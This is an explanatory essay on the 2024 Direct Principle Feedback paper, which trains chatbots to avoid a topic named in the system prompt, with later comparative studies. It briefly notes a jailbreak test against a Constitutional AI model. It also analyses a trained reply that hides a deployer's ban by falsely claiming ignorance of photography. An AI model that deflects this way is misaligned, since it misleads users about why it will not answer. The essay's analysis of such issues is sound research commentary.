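# The 2024 paper "Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback"

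## The problem the paper poses and the methods it started from

A company that builds a chatbot on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) normally gives the model standing instructions before customers use it, some of which are prohibitions. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to train models to obey one such prohibition, the instruction to avoid a named topic. They called the task the Pink Elephant Problem and the training method Direct Principle Feedback (DPF).

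The paper's example is a chatbot that helps British students apply to British universities. Its instructions forbid it to bring up American universities, on which it has no up-to-date information, and tell it to talk about British ones instead. A user then steers the conversation towards Stanford. In the failed reply, the chatbot calls Stanford "an amazing school" and asks about undergraduate programmes there. In the desired reply, it apologises, explains that it cannot answer questions about American universities, and offers to help with an application to a British one.

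American universities are the Pink Elephant here, the topic or entity that the model must not discuss. British universities are the Grey Elephant, the related topic that it should discuss instead. The standing instructions are the system prompt, which the deployer writes before the user speaks. The deployer is whoever puts the model to work, often a different party from the developer who trained it. The Pink Elephant Problem is the task of making a model avoid a Pink Elephant that the deployer names only when the model is in use. The name alludes to the observation that telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. The authors believed that telling a language model not to mention something could backfire in a similar way.

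Nothing is wrong with Stanford as a topic, and a chatbot for American applicants might need the reverse ban. In ordinary safety training, a developer identifies replies it considers bad almost everywhere, such as help with a crime, and trains the model once not to give them. That approach doesn't work here because no developer can foresee every topic that some deployer will have reason to avoid.

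In early 2024, an instruction in the system prompt was often not enough to stop a language model from discussing something. Castricato and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models handled negation poorly, and they describe getting a model to avoid a subject as a difficult and open problem, even for developers who combined prompting with further training.

### One model for any ban

A developer could train a model to avoid discussing only American universities, but a deployer with a different topic to avoid would then need new training examples and a new model. Castricato and colleagues judged that repeating this for every topic would cost too much. They also objected that if developers fix a model's rules during training, the businesses and individuals who later use the model have no say in them.

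"Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback" aims to teach a model the general skill of obeying "don't talk about X" for whatever X it is later given. The paper compares this to an earlier change in language technology, when single models that could follow many kinds of written instruction replaced collections of models built for one task each. It also calls the approach a form of meta-learning, meaning that the model learns how to follow rules it has never seen, whereas ordinary training would teach it one particular rule.

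Several existing techniques for controlling a model fall short of this goal because they require the topic in advance. Model editing changes a model's weights, the stored numbers set by training, to alter a specific fact. Unlearning trains a model to forget a concept. Both require someone to pick the target before deployment and repeat the work for each new one. Activation steering is more flexible because it leaves the weights alone and adjusts the network's internal activity as it runs. It still requires a small set of good and bad sample replies and a short fitting step for each topic, though the paper acknowledges that this is much less demanding than full retraining. The methods closest to the paper's aim change how a model picks its next word so that the prompt has more influence. They don't require the topic in advance, and the paper tests one of them alongside its own method.

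DPF still requires a large set of examples, but only once, at the start. If the training succeeds, the deployer can add each further ban by writing a sentence in the system prompt.

### Learning from preferences

A language model trained only on bulk text can continue a passage but is an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore give it further, much smaller rounds of training, called fine-tuning. In the simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies. These show it what to do, but they include no examples marked as mistakes.

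Preference training supplies the contrast through preference pairs. Each pair consists of two replies to the same conversation, one of them marked as better. In the university example, the polite refusal would be marked as better than the praise of Stanford.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of two replies is better. Developers use the resulting pairs to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which scores replies by how well people would be likely to receive them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot, by trial and error, towards replies that score higher. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a more recent method that the paper uses, learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

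Human judgements are expensive, and RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of them, according to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in *Constitutional AI*, the Anthropic paper on which DPF builds. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at about a dollar or more as of 2026, and sometimes above ten dollars, compared with less than a cent for a judgement from an AI model. Bai and colleagues also noted that a large set of human labels is hard to inspect. Even when a developer publishes the labels, nobody can read them all and state what they jointly train a model to do.

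To address this, they wrote the aims down as about ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, and had an AI model apply them. Preference training in which an AI supplies the judgements is now called RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert describes it as now a default method in the field and credits Constitutional AI with starting it.

### The four steps of Constitutional AI

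Castricato and colleagues break Constitutional AI into four steps. The first is to fine-tune a model on examples of helpful replies. Anthropic's researchers used human feedback for this, and the resulting assistant was so helpful that it would also help with harmful requests.

In the second step the model criticises and rewrites its own replies. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends a fictional app. The researchers then use a scripted prompt to have the model identify ways in which that reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model answers that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. With a second prompt they have it rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The researchers pair this revision with the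 user's original question, replacing the first reply. They can repeat the cycle on the new pair, drawing a principle at random from the constitution each time. They then fine-tune a model on the final revisions.

In the third step, ranking, the newly fine-tuned model writes two replies to each of many harmful prompts. An AI model then answers a multiple-choice question about which reply better fits a given principle. This produces preference pairs without human labeling.

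The fourth step is to train on those rankings. Anthropic's researchers mixed the AI's judgements about harm with human judgements about helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores from that model. The original version of RLAIF thus replaced human labels only for harm. The researchers regarded the second step partly as preparation for the fourth, because it moved the model's replies closer to the target, so less searching was needed during reinforcement learning.

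In 2023, the developers of two open chat models, Zephyr and Starling, used a shorter method that skipped critique and revision. They collected replies from existing models, had an AI rank or score them, and trained on the result. This required only one round of AI feedback and one round of preference training. Lambert notes that Constitutional AI itself is now known largely for its ranking half.

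Castricato and colleagues accept that the shortcut improves a chatbot's general conversation quality, but they doubt that it can teach more complex principles. The university example suggests why. An AI judge can choose only among the replies it receives. If both mention Stanford, neither shows the model how to avoid it. If only one does, the two may also differ in length, tone and accuracy, and the training signal mixes all these differences together. A revision can stay close to the original reply and change mainly the part that breaks the rule, which gives the researcher far more control over what the pair teaches. The argument is plausible, but Castricato and colleagues did not test it directly by training a model on ranked replies for comparison.

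"Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback" proposes a shorter version of Constitutional AI, called Direct Principle Feedback (DPF). One step of Anthropic's method produces a bad reply and an improved version of it, then fine-tunes on the improved version alone. DPF uses both as a preference pair and skips the ranking step.

### The authors and the case for letting deployers choose

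The paper appeared on 12 February 2024 with six authors: Louis Castricato, Nathan Lile, Suraj Anand, Hailey Schoelkopf, Siddharth Verma and Stella Biderman. They were affiliated with the start-up SynthLabs, the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, Brown University and the chatbot company character.ai. The statement of contributions credits Castricato and Lile with the idea for the problem and the method. Anand generated the dataset and designed the evaluation, Schoelkopf trained the models, and Biderman advised the project.

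SynthLabs began as a project inside EleutherAI. It launched publicly at the end of the same month with money from Microsoft's venture fund and a fund of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Bloomberg's report on the launch, *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* (Metz, 2024), used the Pink Elephant paper to illustrate the company's approach. Lile told Bloomberg that the company's tools would let customers "decide what alignment means for your business or your personal preferences". He was chief executive and Castricato was chief technology officer, according to *Why We Invested In Synth Labs* (Stewart and Dixit, 2024), a post by two of the Microsoft fund's investors.

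The company's pitch is close to the paper's argument that controlling a model at the time of use lets more of the people it affects help decide how it behaves and fit its limits to their own setting. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, a podcast recorded two weeks after the paper came out, Castricato linked the paper to the prospect of "swapping rules in and out during inference", so that one model could serve two people with different preferences. He asked what entitles anyone to rank one opinion above another if both are safe. He also said that when companies, the paying customers, hear the word alignment, they think of their business objectives and culture, staying within the law, and avoiding a public-relations disaster.

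Castricato and colleagues therefore had a commercial stake in the view that deployers should choose, but others held similar views. EleutherAI has long maintained that decisions about the future of AI should not rest with the employees of a few companies that develop it for profit. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic conceded in a footnote that they had picked their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that a larger set of stakeholders should rework them and adapt them to a model's intended use and location. Their method requires a new round of training whenever the principles change. Castricato and colleagues wanted deployers to be able to make such changes with a written instruction, and they suggested that future work let deployers adjust a model's safety behaviour in the same way. This proposal goes much further than keeping a university chatbot on its subject, because a deployer might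 use the same freedom to loosen a restriction that the developer had good reason to impose.

Censors could use a method that makes a model avoid a subject on command, as the authors acknowledge in their ethics section. They argue that the benefits outweigh this risk because more stakeholders and users will be able to make their own informed choices about moderation, for instance in light of their cultural context.

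The answer is strongest for people who run an open model themselves and write their own system prompt. It is weaker for everyone else, because the informed choice is the deployer's. The applicant who asks about Stanford did not write the ban and usually cannot see it, so it matters a lot whether the chatbot admits that a ban exists. In the university example it more or less does, by telling the user that it cannot answer questions about American institutions. But the paper does not require this. In one reply that the paper singles out as graceful, the trained model apologises that it is "not an expert in photography" and then turns to still-life painting. A user who reads that will probably assume that the chatbot knows little about cameras, and has no reason to suspect that somebody told it to avoid them.

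## How Direct Principle Feedback makes its data and trains a model

Direct Principle Feedback can skip ranking because a revised reply should be better than the original. It uses the revision as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one.

Castricato and colleagues used DPO to train the model on pairs of original and revised replies. The critique only helps the revising model write its revision, and the model being trained never trains on the critique's text. The abstract is therefore a little misleading when it describes the method as using DPO "directly on critiques and revisions".

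*Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), a recipe from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, appeared eleven days before the Pink Elephant paper. It builds its preference pairs in the same way but keeps more of Anthropic's procedure. The engineers split about 42,600 provocative prompts in half, fine-tuned a model on revised replies to one half, and then ran DPO on the original and revised replies to the other. In a small safety test, the model avoided harmful replies to all ten prompts, and to five of the ten once the engineers added a jailbreak, a text written to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The results were the same with and without the DPO stage. Ten prompts could reveal only a large difference, but the test gave no sign that training on the pairs, which is all DPF does, added anything to plain imitation of the revisions.

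### From a topic to a training pair

Castricato and colleagues needed many conversations in which a chatbot plausibly breaks a ban. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for 200 topics that people talk about in daily life, then manually removed those that no sensible chatbot would cover, such as the legal system of extraterrestrial life.

For the remaining topics, the researchers asked GPT-4 for subjects and their "top alternatives/competitors". This gave about 2,500 pairs, including Nike and Adidas, Staples and Office Depot, and absurdism and existentialism. They checked that the two members of each pair were real alternatives and that a non-expert could tell them apart. The members must be closely related so that a conversation can move naturally from the Grey Elephant to the Pink Elephant.

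In one of these pairs, live orchestral performance is the Pink Elephant and synthesized music concert is the Grey Elephant. From this point on, StableBeluga2-70B, an open model derived from Meta's Llama 2, generated most of the text. The researchers generally had it produce two versions of a text and chose between them by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model.

The model first generated 50 themes that could lead a conversation from the Grey Elephant to the Pink one. One theme for the concert pair was "crossover concerts". Conversations written from a theme alone were not fluent or realistic enough, so the researchers had the model write a plan before each one. The plan for crossover concerts has five steps: discuss music preferences, mention live concerts, ask about a favourite concert experience, introduce crossover concerts, and recommend a live orchestral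 performance. The model then wrote a conversation that followed the plan, in messages of a sentence or two. The chatbot brought up the Pink Elephant in its last message.

Suppose a user who loves synthesizer shows asks for something that mixes styles, and the chatbot answers, "Try a live orchestral performance, since many orchestras now play rock." (The quotes in this example are invented.) StableBeluga2-70B then criticises this last message for mentioning the forbidden subject and rewrites it as "Try a synthesized music concert that borrows from classical pieces." The earlier messages stay unchanged.

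The researchers took the plan out of the model's input before the critique. When they left it in, the model tended not to remove the Pink Elephant, presumably because the plan ended with an instruction to recommend one.

A finished training example consists of a system prompt, the conversation, and the two versions of the chatbot's last message. The system prompt bans the Pink Elephant and names the Grey Elephant as the subject to turn to. The banned subject changes from pair to pair, which is meant to teach the model the general rule. But the conversations start on the Grey Elephant and drift towards the Pink one, so a model could get many pairs right by favouring whichever reply stays on the earlier subject, without using the ban. Castricato and colleagues also tested the trained model with no ban in place, which helps to detect such a shortcut.

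*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes a later method that would address this problem in the training data. It keeps a faulty reply and reverses the instructions the reply broke, so that the reply becomes correct. With Pink Elephants, a developer could swap the two names in the system prompt, which would make the orchestral recommendation the preferred reply. A model trained on both versions would have to base its reply on which name the prompt bans.

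### Cleaning, size and cost

The researchers cut each conversation off at the chatbot's first mention of the Pink Elephant. They then discarded a conversation if the chatbot still mentioned it before the last message, if the original last message did not mention it, or if the revised last message did.

To detect mentions of the Pink Elephant, the researchers used two counts of how many characters differ between strings (Levenshtein and Hamming distance) and a comparison of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They set a threshold of 0.8 for the embedding similarity between the last message and the Pink Elephant because the remaining data looked better and the filter did not discard too much.

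These filters check only for the forbidden subject. If the revising model habitually added apologies or wrote longer replies, those habits would appear in the preferred replies, and the trained model could learn them along with the rule. Hugging Face's engineers saw an obvious case of this when revisions opened with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", and they had to add sample dialogues to the prompt to suppress them.

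The final dataset has 162,000 conversations in 29 domains, including sports, health, business and politics. The researchers put 96% of the Pink Elephant pairs into training, 2% into validation and 2% into testing, with no pair in more than one part. A model therefore can't get a good test score by memorising the pairs used in training. The test set should have around 3,000 conversations, but they cover only about 50 of the 2,500 pairs and come from the same generator as the training data.

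Generating the final data took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Prototyping, which meant working out how to get usable conversations from the model, took roughly 20,000 to 30,000 more hours.

### The DPO loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a single preference pair, the loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is:

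L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here x is the system prompt and the conversation so far, y₁ is the revised reply and y₂ is the original. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after x. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The training algorithm averages the loss over many pairs.

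Each of the two inner logarithms is a log-ratio that measures how much training has changed the probability of one reply. Both are 0 at the start, because the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.693. Suppose training raises the revision's log-ratio to 1 and lowers the original's to −3. The revision is then about 2.7 times as likely as before, and the original is about a twentieth as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 4, so at the paper's β of 0.5 the loss falls to −log σ(2), or about 0.127. At β = 0.1, a common choice, the same gap gives −log σ(0.4), or about 0.513, which is still most of the starting loss.

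To get the loss down to 0.127 at β = 0.1, training would have to widen the gap to 20. A gap of 4 multiplies the odds of the revision against the original response by 55, while a gap of 20 multiplies them by nearly 500 million. With a large β, training can therefore reach a low loss while keeping the model close to where it began. Castricato and colleagues chose 0.5 because they wanted a model that behaved like the starting model except that it could avoid a topic when told to.

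A larger β also makes each pair's pull on the weights fade sooner as the gap grows. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for a given β, the pull is proportional to σ(−β × gap). At a gap of 4, it has dropped to about a quarter of its starting strength if β is 0.5, but only to about four-fifths if β is 0.1.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios for the revised and original replies. Log-ratios of −1 and −5 give the same loss as +1 and −3, even though −1 means the model has become less likely to give the revised reply. DPO therefore trains the model to raise the revision's probability relative to the original's, which is weaker than teaching it to write the revision.

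### The starting model and the length of training

The researchers trained two versions of OpenHermes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). They chose OpenHermes because it already followed instructions well and because it belongs to the Llama 2 family. Llama 2's licence did not let them train models outside that family on text from Llama 2 derivatives such as StableBeluga2.

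The researchers used DPO without first doing supervised fine-tuning on the new data. OpenHermes had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and they considered conversations in which the user raises the Pink Elephant and the chatbot has to steer away to be poor examples to imitate. They don't explain why imitating only the revised last messages would have been a problem. However, Rafailov and colleagues had advised fine-tuning on the preferred replies first when preference pairs come from another model, as they do here, so that the reference model is familiar with that kind of text.

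Imitating revisions carries its own risk. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated Constitutional AI on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and found that many of the model's revisions contained strings of emojis. After fine-tuning on these revisions, the model ended its answers by repeating the same polite closing sentences.

Each update of the weights used 64 examples, so one pass through the training data took roughly 2,400 updates. The researchers tried up to three passes, or epochs, on the 7-billion-parameter model, but the second and third improved avoidance only marginally. They trained the final models for one epoch to preserve general usefulness, and suggested that the high β might be why the extra epochs did so little. That explanation is consistent with the way a pair's influence on the weights fades as the model learns to prefer the better response.

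A figure caption in the paper says that the choice of DPO is arbitrary and that another objective could replace it. The authors tried one replacement, ILQL, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on a fixed dataset, but could not find settings that worked. The model either mentioned the Pink Elephant or produced incoherent text.

### Revised pairs against ranked pairs

Castricato and colleagues did not compare revised pairs with ranked ones. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues made that comparison for general chat quality six months later, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024).

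They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 32,000 varied prompts, and built four sets of answer pairs. For the revised set, the model answered each prompt and GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, improved the answer while changing as little as possible. In one example, it corrected a miscount of the Paris restaurants in a table and kept the answer's outline. For the two ranked sets, an AI judge chose the better of two answers, which both came from the model in training in one set and from other models in the other. For the last set, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer to each prompt, which automatically counted as better than the model's own.

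They trained on each set with DPO and with several other objectives, including a new one called APO-zero. Unlike DPO, APO-zero explicitly pushes the preferred reply's probability up and the rejected reply's down. The table gives the change in score on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, one saved after each epoch.

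| Training pairs | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Ranked, answers from the model in training | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Ranked, answers from other models | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
| Fresh answer from stronger model preferred | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

Revised pairs gave the study's best result, but only with APO-zero. With DPO, the objective that DPF uses, they did much worse than ranked pairs on the June questions and about the same on the August ones. The results are weak evidence that revision beats ranking regardless of the training method.

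The bottom row is more favorable to DPF. In both that set and the revised one, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers and the model in training wrote the rejected ones. The model improved when the preferred answers were revisions, but got worse under both objectives when they were unrelated fresh answers. The control that revision provides clearly mattered there, but it was incomplete. DPO on revised pairs also lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters on average, compared with 341 for ranked pairs from the same model.

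D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to its loss, which leaves open whether each reply's probability rises or falls. In their runs, DPO first behaved like APO-zero, then lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected replies. This is undesirable when the preferred replies are much better than anything the model would write unaided.

Their results are hard to apply to DPF because the settings differ. Their rejected answers came from the model being trained, whereas DPF's came from StableBeluga2-70B, which was following a plan. Their reviser was stronger than the model that wrote the first answer, while DPF used one model for both. They trained for 18 epochs with a β of 0.1, and DPF trained for one epoch with a β of 0.5. The biggest difference is that they aimed to improve general quality, while DPF aims to make a model obey a ban. A judge can almost always rank two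 answers by general quality, but two sampled replies will often both break a ban or both obey it. Revision may well help more with bans, but nobody has run the comparison on Pink Elephants.

### Later evidence on what a pair should contain

Studies from 2025 disagree about how much the difference between the two replies in a pair matters. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) scored preference datasets by dividing the difference in quality between two replies by their total difference in wording and in the probability the model assigns them. Datasets with higher scores tended to produce better chat models, with a correlation of 0.59. The study did not test revised pairs, but a careful revision is designed to score well on this kind of measure.

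Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argued that the quality of the preferred reply matters most. Better preferred replies consistently improved results, but varying the quality of the rejected replies while keeping the preferred ones fixed made little difference. They concluded that a sharper contrast between the two helps mainly by raising the quality of the preferred reply. If that applied to DPF, its success would owe more to good revisions than to how closely they match the originals. However, their theory assumes that the two replies in a pair are independent, and a revision depends heavily on its original.

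The source of the rejected replies can still matter. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of AI counsellors, DPO with scripted bad replies taught the model to tell good replies from bad with nearly 80% accuracy but did not change what it wrote. Training had only made the model less likely to give replies it already avoided. Its behaviour changed once the researchers added the model's own failed replies. DPF's rejected replies are also scripted by another model, but the method probably works because they show a mistake OpenHermes often makes by itself.

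In July 2024, Castricato and Schoelkopf, who worked on the paper, returned to its method with Lambert, whom Castricato and colleagues had thanked for comments, and others. They released the dataset described in the *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions Technical Report*. They had three language models each generate both sides of conversations from a plan written beforehand, and explored making preference pairs by revising the last turn to follow written principles. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning, with a rewritten chain of steps as the preferred reply and the model's raw attempts as the rejected ones.

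Other developers have skipped ranking without revising answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes preference data in which part of the set pairs answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one and labels the larger model's answer as preferred. Its multi-turn pairs differ only in the last turn, as DPF's do. Lambert writes in his textbook that Constitutional AI has many extensions, but that few have been documented as clear improvements to training recipes.

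## Tests of whether the training works

Castricato and colleagues tested their models on dialogues they had held back from training. They removed the chatbot's last message from each dialogue, had a model write a new one, and recorded whether it mentioned the Pink Elephant. They tested each model with two system prompts, one that banned the Pink Elephant and named the Grey one, and one that left the Pink Elephant out. The base rate is the share of replies that mentioned the Pink Elephant under the second prompt.

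The dialogues vary in difficulty. In some, the user asks about the Pink Elephant directly. In others, mentioning it would be odd, so a model can easily avoid it.

### GPT-4 as judge

GPT-4 judged whether each reply broke the ban by containing "any direct or indirect mention" of the Pink Elephant. It received the user's last question and the new reply. To check its judgements, two authors labelled 200 replies, 50 from each of the untrained OpenHermes-13B, the two DPF models and GPT-4. They had the same information as GPT-4 and didn't know which model had written a reply or how anyone else had labelled it. GPT-4 agreed with one author on 98.5% of the replies and with the other on 94.5%. The two authors agreed with each other on 95.5%.

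GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as a person at this task, which is good enough for measuring large effects but less reassuring for close comparisons between models. With 50 replies per model, a single mistake shifts the result by two percentage points, so the check could easily have missed a slight bias towards one model. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a later study of how well commercial models keep to constraints over several turns, found that the ranking of the models depended on which AI did the judging.

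The wording of the question to GPT-4 is another problem. In the paper's university example, the desired reply tells the user that the chatbot cannot answer questions about American universities, which directly mentions the Pink Elephant. If GPT-4 followed its instructions literally, it marked such replies as failures, but would have passed a chatbot that changed the subject without explanation. Some of the violations in the results may therefore be honest refusals, and the paper gives no count of them.

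### The results

The figures below are the share of replies that mentioned the Pink Elephant. Llama-2-13B-Chat is Meta's own chat version of Llama 2.

| Model | Without the ban (base rate) | With the ban | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 0.33 ± 0.010 | 0.36 ± 0.010 | −0.03 ± 0.013 |
| OpenHermes-7B after DPF | 0.34 ± 0.010 | 0.17 ± 0.008 | 0.17 ± 0.012 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 0.34 ± 0.010 | 0.34 ± 0.010 | 0.00 ± 0.013 |
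| OpenHermes-13B after DPF | 0.34 ± 0.010 | 0.15 ± 0.010 | 0.19 ± 0.012 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.33 ± 0.009 | 0.25 ± 0.009 | 0.08 ± 0.013 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 ± 0.009 | 0.13 ± 0.009 | 0.20 ± 0.013 |

The paper's text defines the "With Prompt" column as the share of dialogues in which the model avoided the Pink Elephant. That must be a mistake, because the table's caption describes the figures as rates of mention, with lower rates being better.

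Before DPF, telling the OpenHermes models not to mention a Pink Elephant did not usefully reduce their mentions of it. After DPF, the instruction removed half of the 7-billion-parameter model's mentions and 56% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. By comparison, it removed about 61% of GPT-4's mentions and only a quarter of Llama-2-13B-Chat's. This is a large improvement from a single pass through the training data, and the tests used subjects that had not been Pink Elephants in training.

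The base rates barely changed, so the DPF models had not simply learned to always stay on a conversation's opening subject. They could still have learned to do so whenever the system prompt contains a ban, whatever it bans. A ban on an unrelated subject would have tested this, but the paper reports no such test.

Results for longer training come from the validation dialogues, a separate held-out set. On these, the 7-billion-parameter model avoided the Pink Elephant in 65.6% of cases before training, 80.2% after one epoch, 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three. After one epoch, it scored 83% on the test dialogues, almost three points higher than on the validation set. Each set covers only about 50 Pink Elephant pairs, so the choice of pairs may well shift a score by a few points.

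Castricato and colleagues also tried classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. At a strength of 1.5, it changed no model's rate of mentions by more than one percentage point. This is unsurprising for the untrained models, since the ban had made almost no difference for guidance to amplify, but guidance did not help the trained models either. The researchers also failed to get another training method, ILQL, working, and suspected that it needed a more carefully designed reward.

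DPF did little harm to the models' general abilities. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten, the smaller model's score rose from 5.19 to 5.28 and the larger model's fell from 6.28 to 6.09. Average scores on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness rose slightly, from 57.40 to 58.12 for the smaller model and from 61.36 to 61.75 for the larger one. The paper gives no margins of error, and the changes are small enough to be noise.

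"Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback" also examines sample outputs. It finds the trained models coherent, fluent and usually graceful at changing the subject. When asked directly about the Pink Elephant, the untrained models often ignored the ban. Sometimes they answered the question, then apologised and said they were not allowed to discuss it.

### The comparison with GPT-4

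According to the abstract, the 13-billion-parameter model performs as well as GPT-4 on this test. The paper does not explain its ± figures, but if they are standard errors, the two-point gap between 0.15 and 0.13 is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so rough parity is a fair description. The 7-billion-parameter model is four points behind GPT-4, or about 3.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, so calling that rough parity would be too generous. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these calculations suggest, because the thousands of dialogues are built on some 50 pairs and are therefore not independent.

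The trained model matched GPT-4, but both still broke the ban in about one reply in seven. The test dialogues were meant to draw out the forbidden subject, so ordinary customers would probably trigger fewer breaches. Still, a deployer who needed the ban for legal reasons could not have relied on either model.

The DPF models also had the advantage of training on roughly 155,000 dialogues from the same generator as the test, which GPT-4 had not done. However, GPT-4 had proposed the topics and the Pink Elephant pairs, and it judged its own replies as well as the other models'. The table understates how well the DPF models did relative to GPT-4 if GPT-4 judged itself leniently, and overstates it if more of GPT-4's "mentions" than theirs were open refusals. The published figures are not enough to tell whether either happened.

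The table leaves out comparisons that are more important for judging DPF. Castricato and colleagues did not train a model on the same task with full Constitutional AI, ranked replies, or supervised fine-tuning on the revisions. Their results show that training on these pairs works much better than a system prompt alone, but not that it works better than other ways of training.

The test also covers a narrow version of the problem. It scores one reply per dialogue, after a conversation in which the chatbot has so far obeyed the ban, so it does not measure whether a model keeps obeying when a user persists. The reported rates count only mentions of the Pink Elephant, so a reply could pass while ignoring the user's question. "Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback" leaves bans on two or more subjects, and on whole categories, to future work, although its opening example needs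 a category ban because the chatbot has to recognise Stanford as an American university.

### Distractions written by people

Two months later, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) tested a related skill, partly on human-written material. Their paper, *CantTalkAboutThis*, cites the Pink Elephant paper as earlier work on keeping chatbots on topic. Each chatbot has a narrow job, such as booking a flight, and a long system prompt describing what to discuss and how. The test is whether the chatbot declines "distractors", user messages meant to pull it away from that job.

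They generated 1,080 dialogues in nine fields, such as health, insurance and banking, and had an AI model write five distractors for each. The reply to every distractor was a stock apology saying that the chatbot could answer only questions related to its scenario. They kept the banking dialogues for testing and used supervised fine-tuning to train models to imitate the rest. They also asked two experts to write new distractors for 20 of the banking dialogues.

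The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of distractors that the model declined, and precision, the share of its refusals that were of real distractors. A model needs both to be high to score well. On the human-written distractors, training raised Llama-3-8B's F1 from 0.278 to 0.885. The share of distractors it declined rose from 16% to 81%, and it still engaged with 99.5% of legitimate messages. GPT-4-Turbo, without special training, scored 0.675.

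The scoring may overstate the trained models' performance. Sreedhar and colleagues identified refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I am sorry". They had told every model to use a set phrase, but only the trained ones had been trained to use it, and a model that steered the user back in other words might have received no credit. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss. It came from simply imitating about a thousand dialogues, which makes the DPF paper's lack of a supervised baseline a more serious gap.

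Every model tested on both sets did worse on the human-written distractors than on the synthetic ones. GPT-4-Turbo's F1 fell from 0.815 to 0.675, and that of a 43-billion-parameter model trained on dialogues written by GPT-4-Turbo fell from 0.993 to 0.840. Mixtral-Instruct, an open model, declined 47% of the synthetic distractors but only 5% of the human-written ones. The synthetic distractors tended to change the subject abruptly, while those written by experts more often stayed close to it. After a user books a flight to Miami, for instance, a request for a good book is easy to recognise as off-topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like part of the same conversation.

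DPF's test is entirely synthetic, so its success rates may be too high for conversations with real people. The drop might not be as steep as NVIDIA's, because the Pink Elephant dialogues were built to drift gradually between closely related subjects. The two tests also measure different things. Only 4.4% of NVIDIA's synthetic distractors and 17.5% of its human-written ones concerned a topic that the system prompt explicitly disallowed. Most of the others strayed outside the permitted topics or broke rules about the conversation's flow or tone. A model can be good at staying within an assigned role and still be poor at avoiding one named subject that comes up naturally in that role.

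### How well later models obey topic limits

All the models in these two studies are now several generations old. More recent tests use neither the Pink Elephant dialogues nor a DPF model, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those in the table above. They do show how much ordinary development has reduced the problem and where it remains.

A single, plain request is now much less likely to make a model break a prohibition. For a later study, *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025), several members of the NVIDIA team wrote 300 company policies and drew from them 1,100 prohibitions whose violation is visible in the conversation. Six models clearly violated these in 10% to 19% of replies without the policy, and in under 4% with it in the system prompt. GPT-4o's rate fell from 9.6% to 0.2%. Small models have also improved at avoiding forbidden words.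 In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played the guessing game Taboo in Italian. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt raised the share of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions that avoided them from 34.0% to 91.2%.

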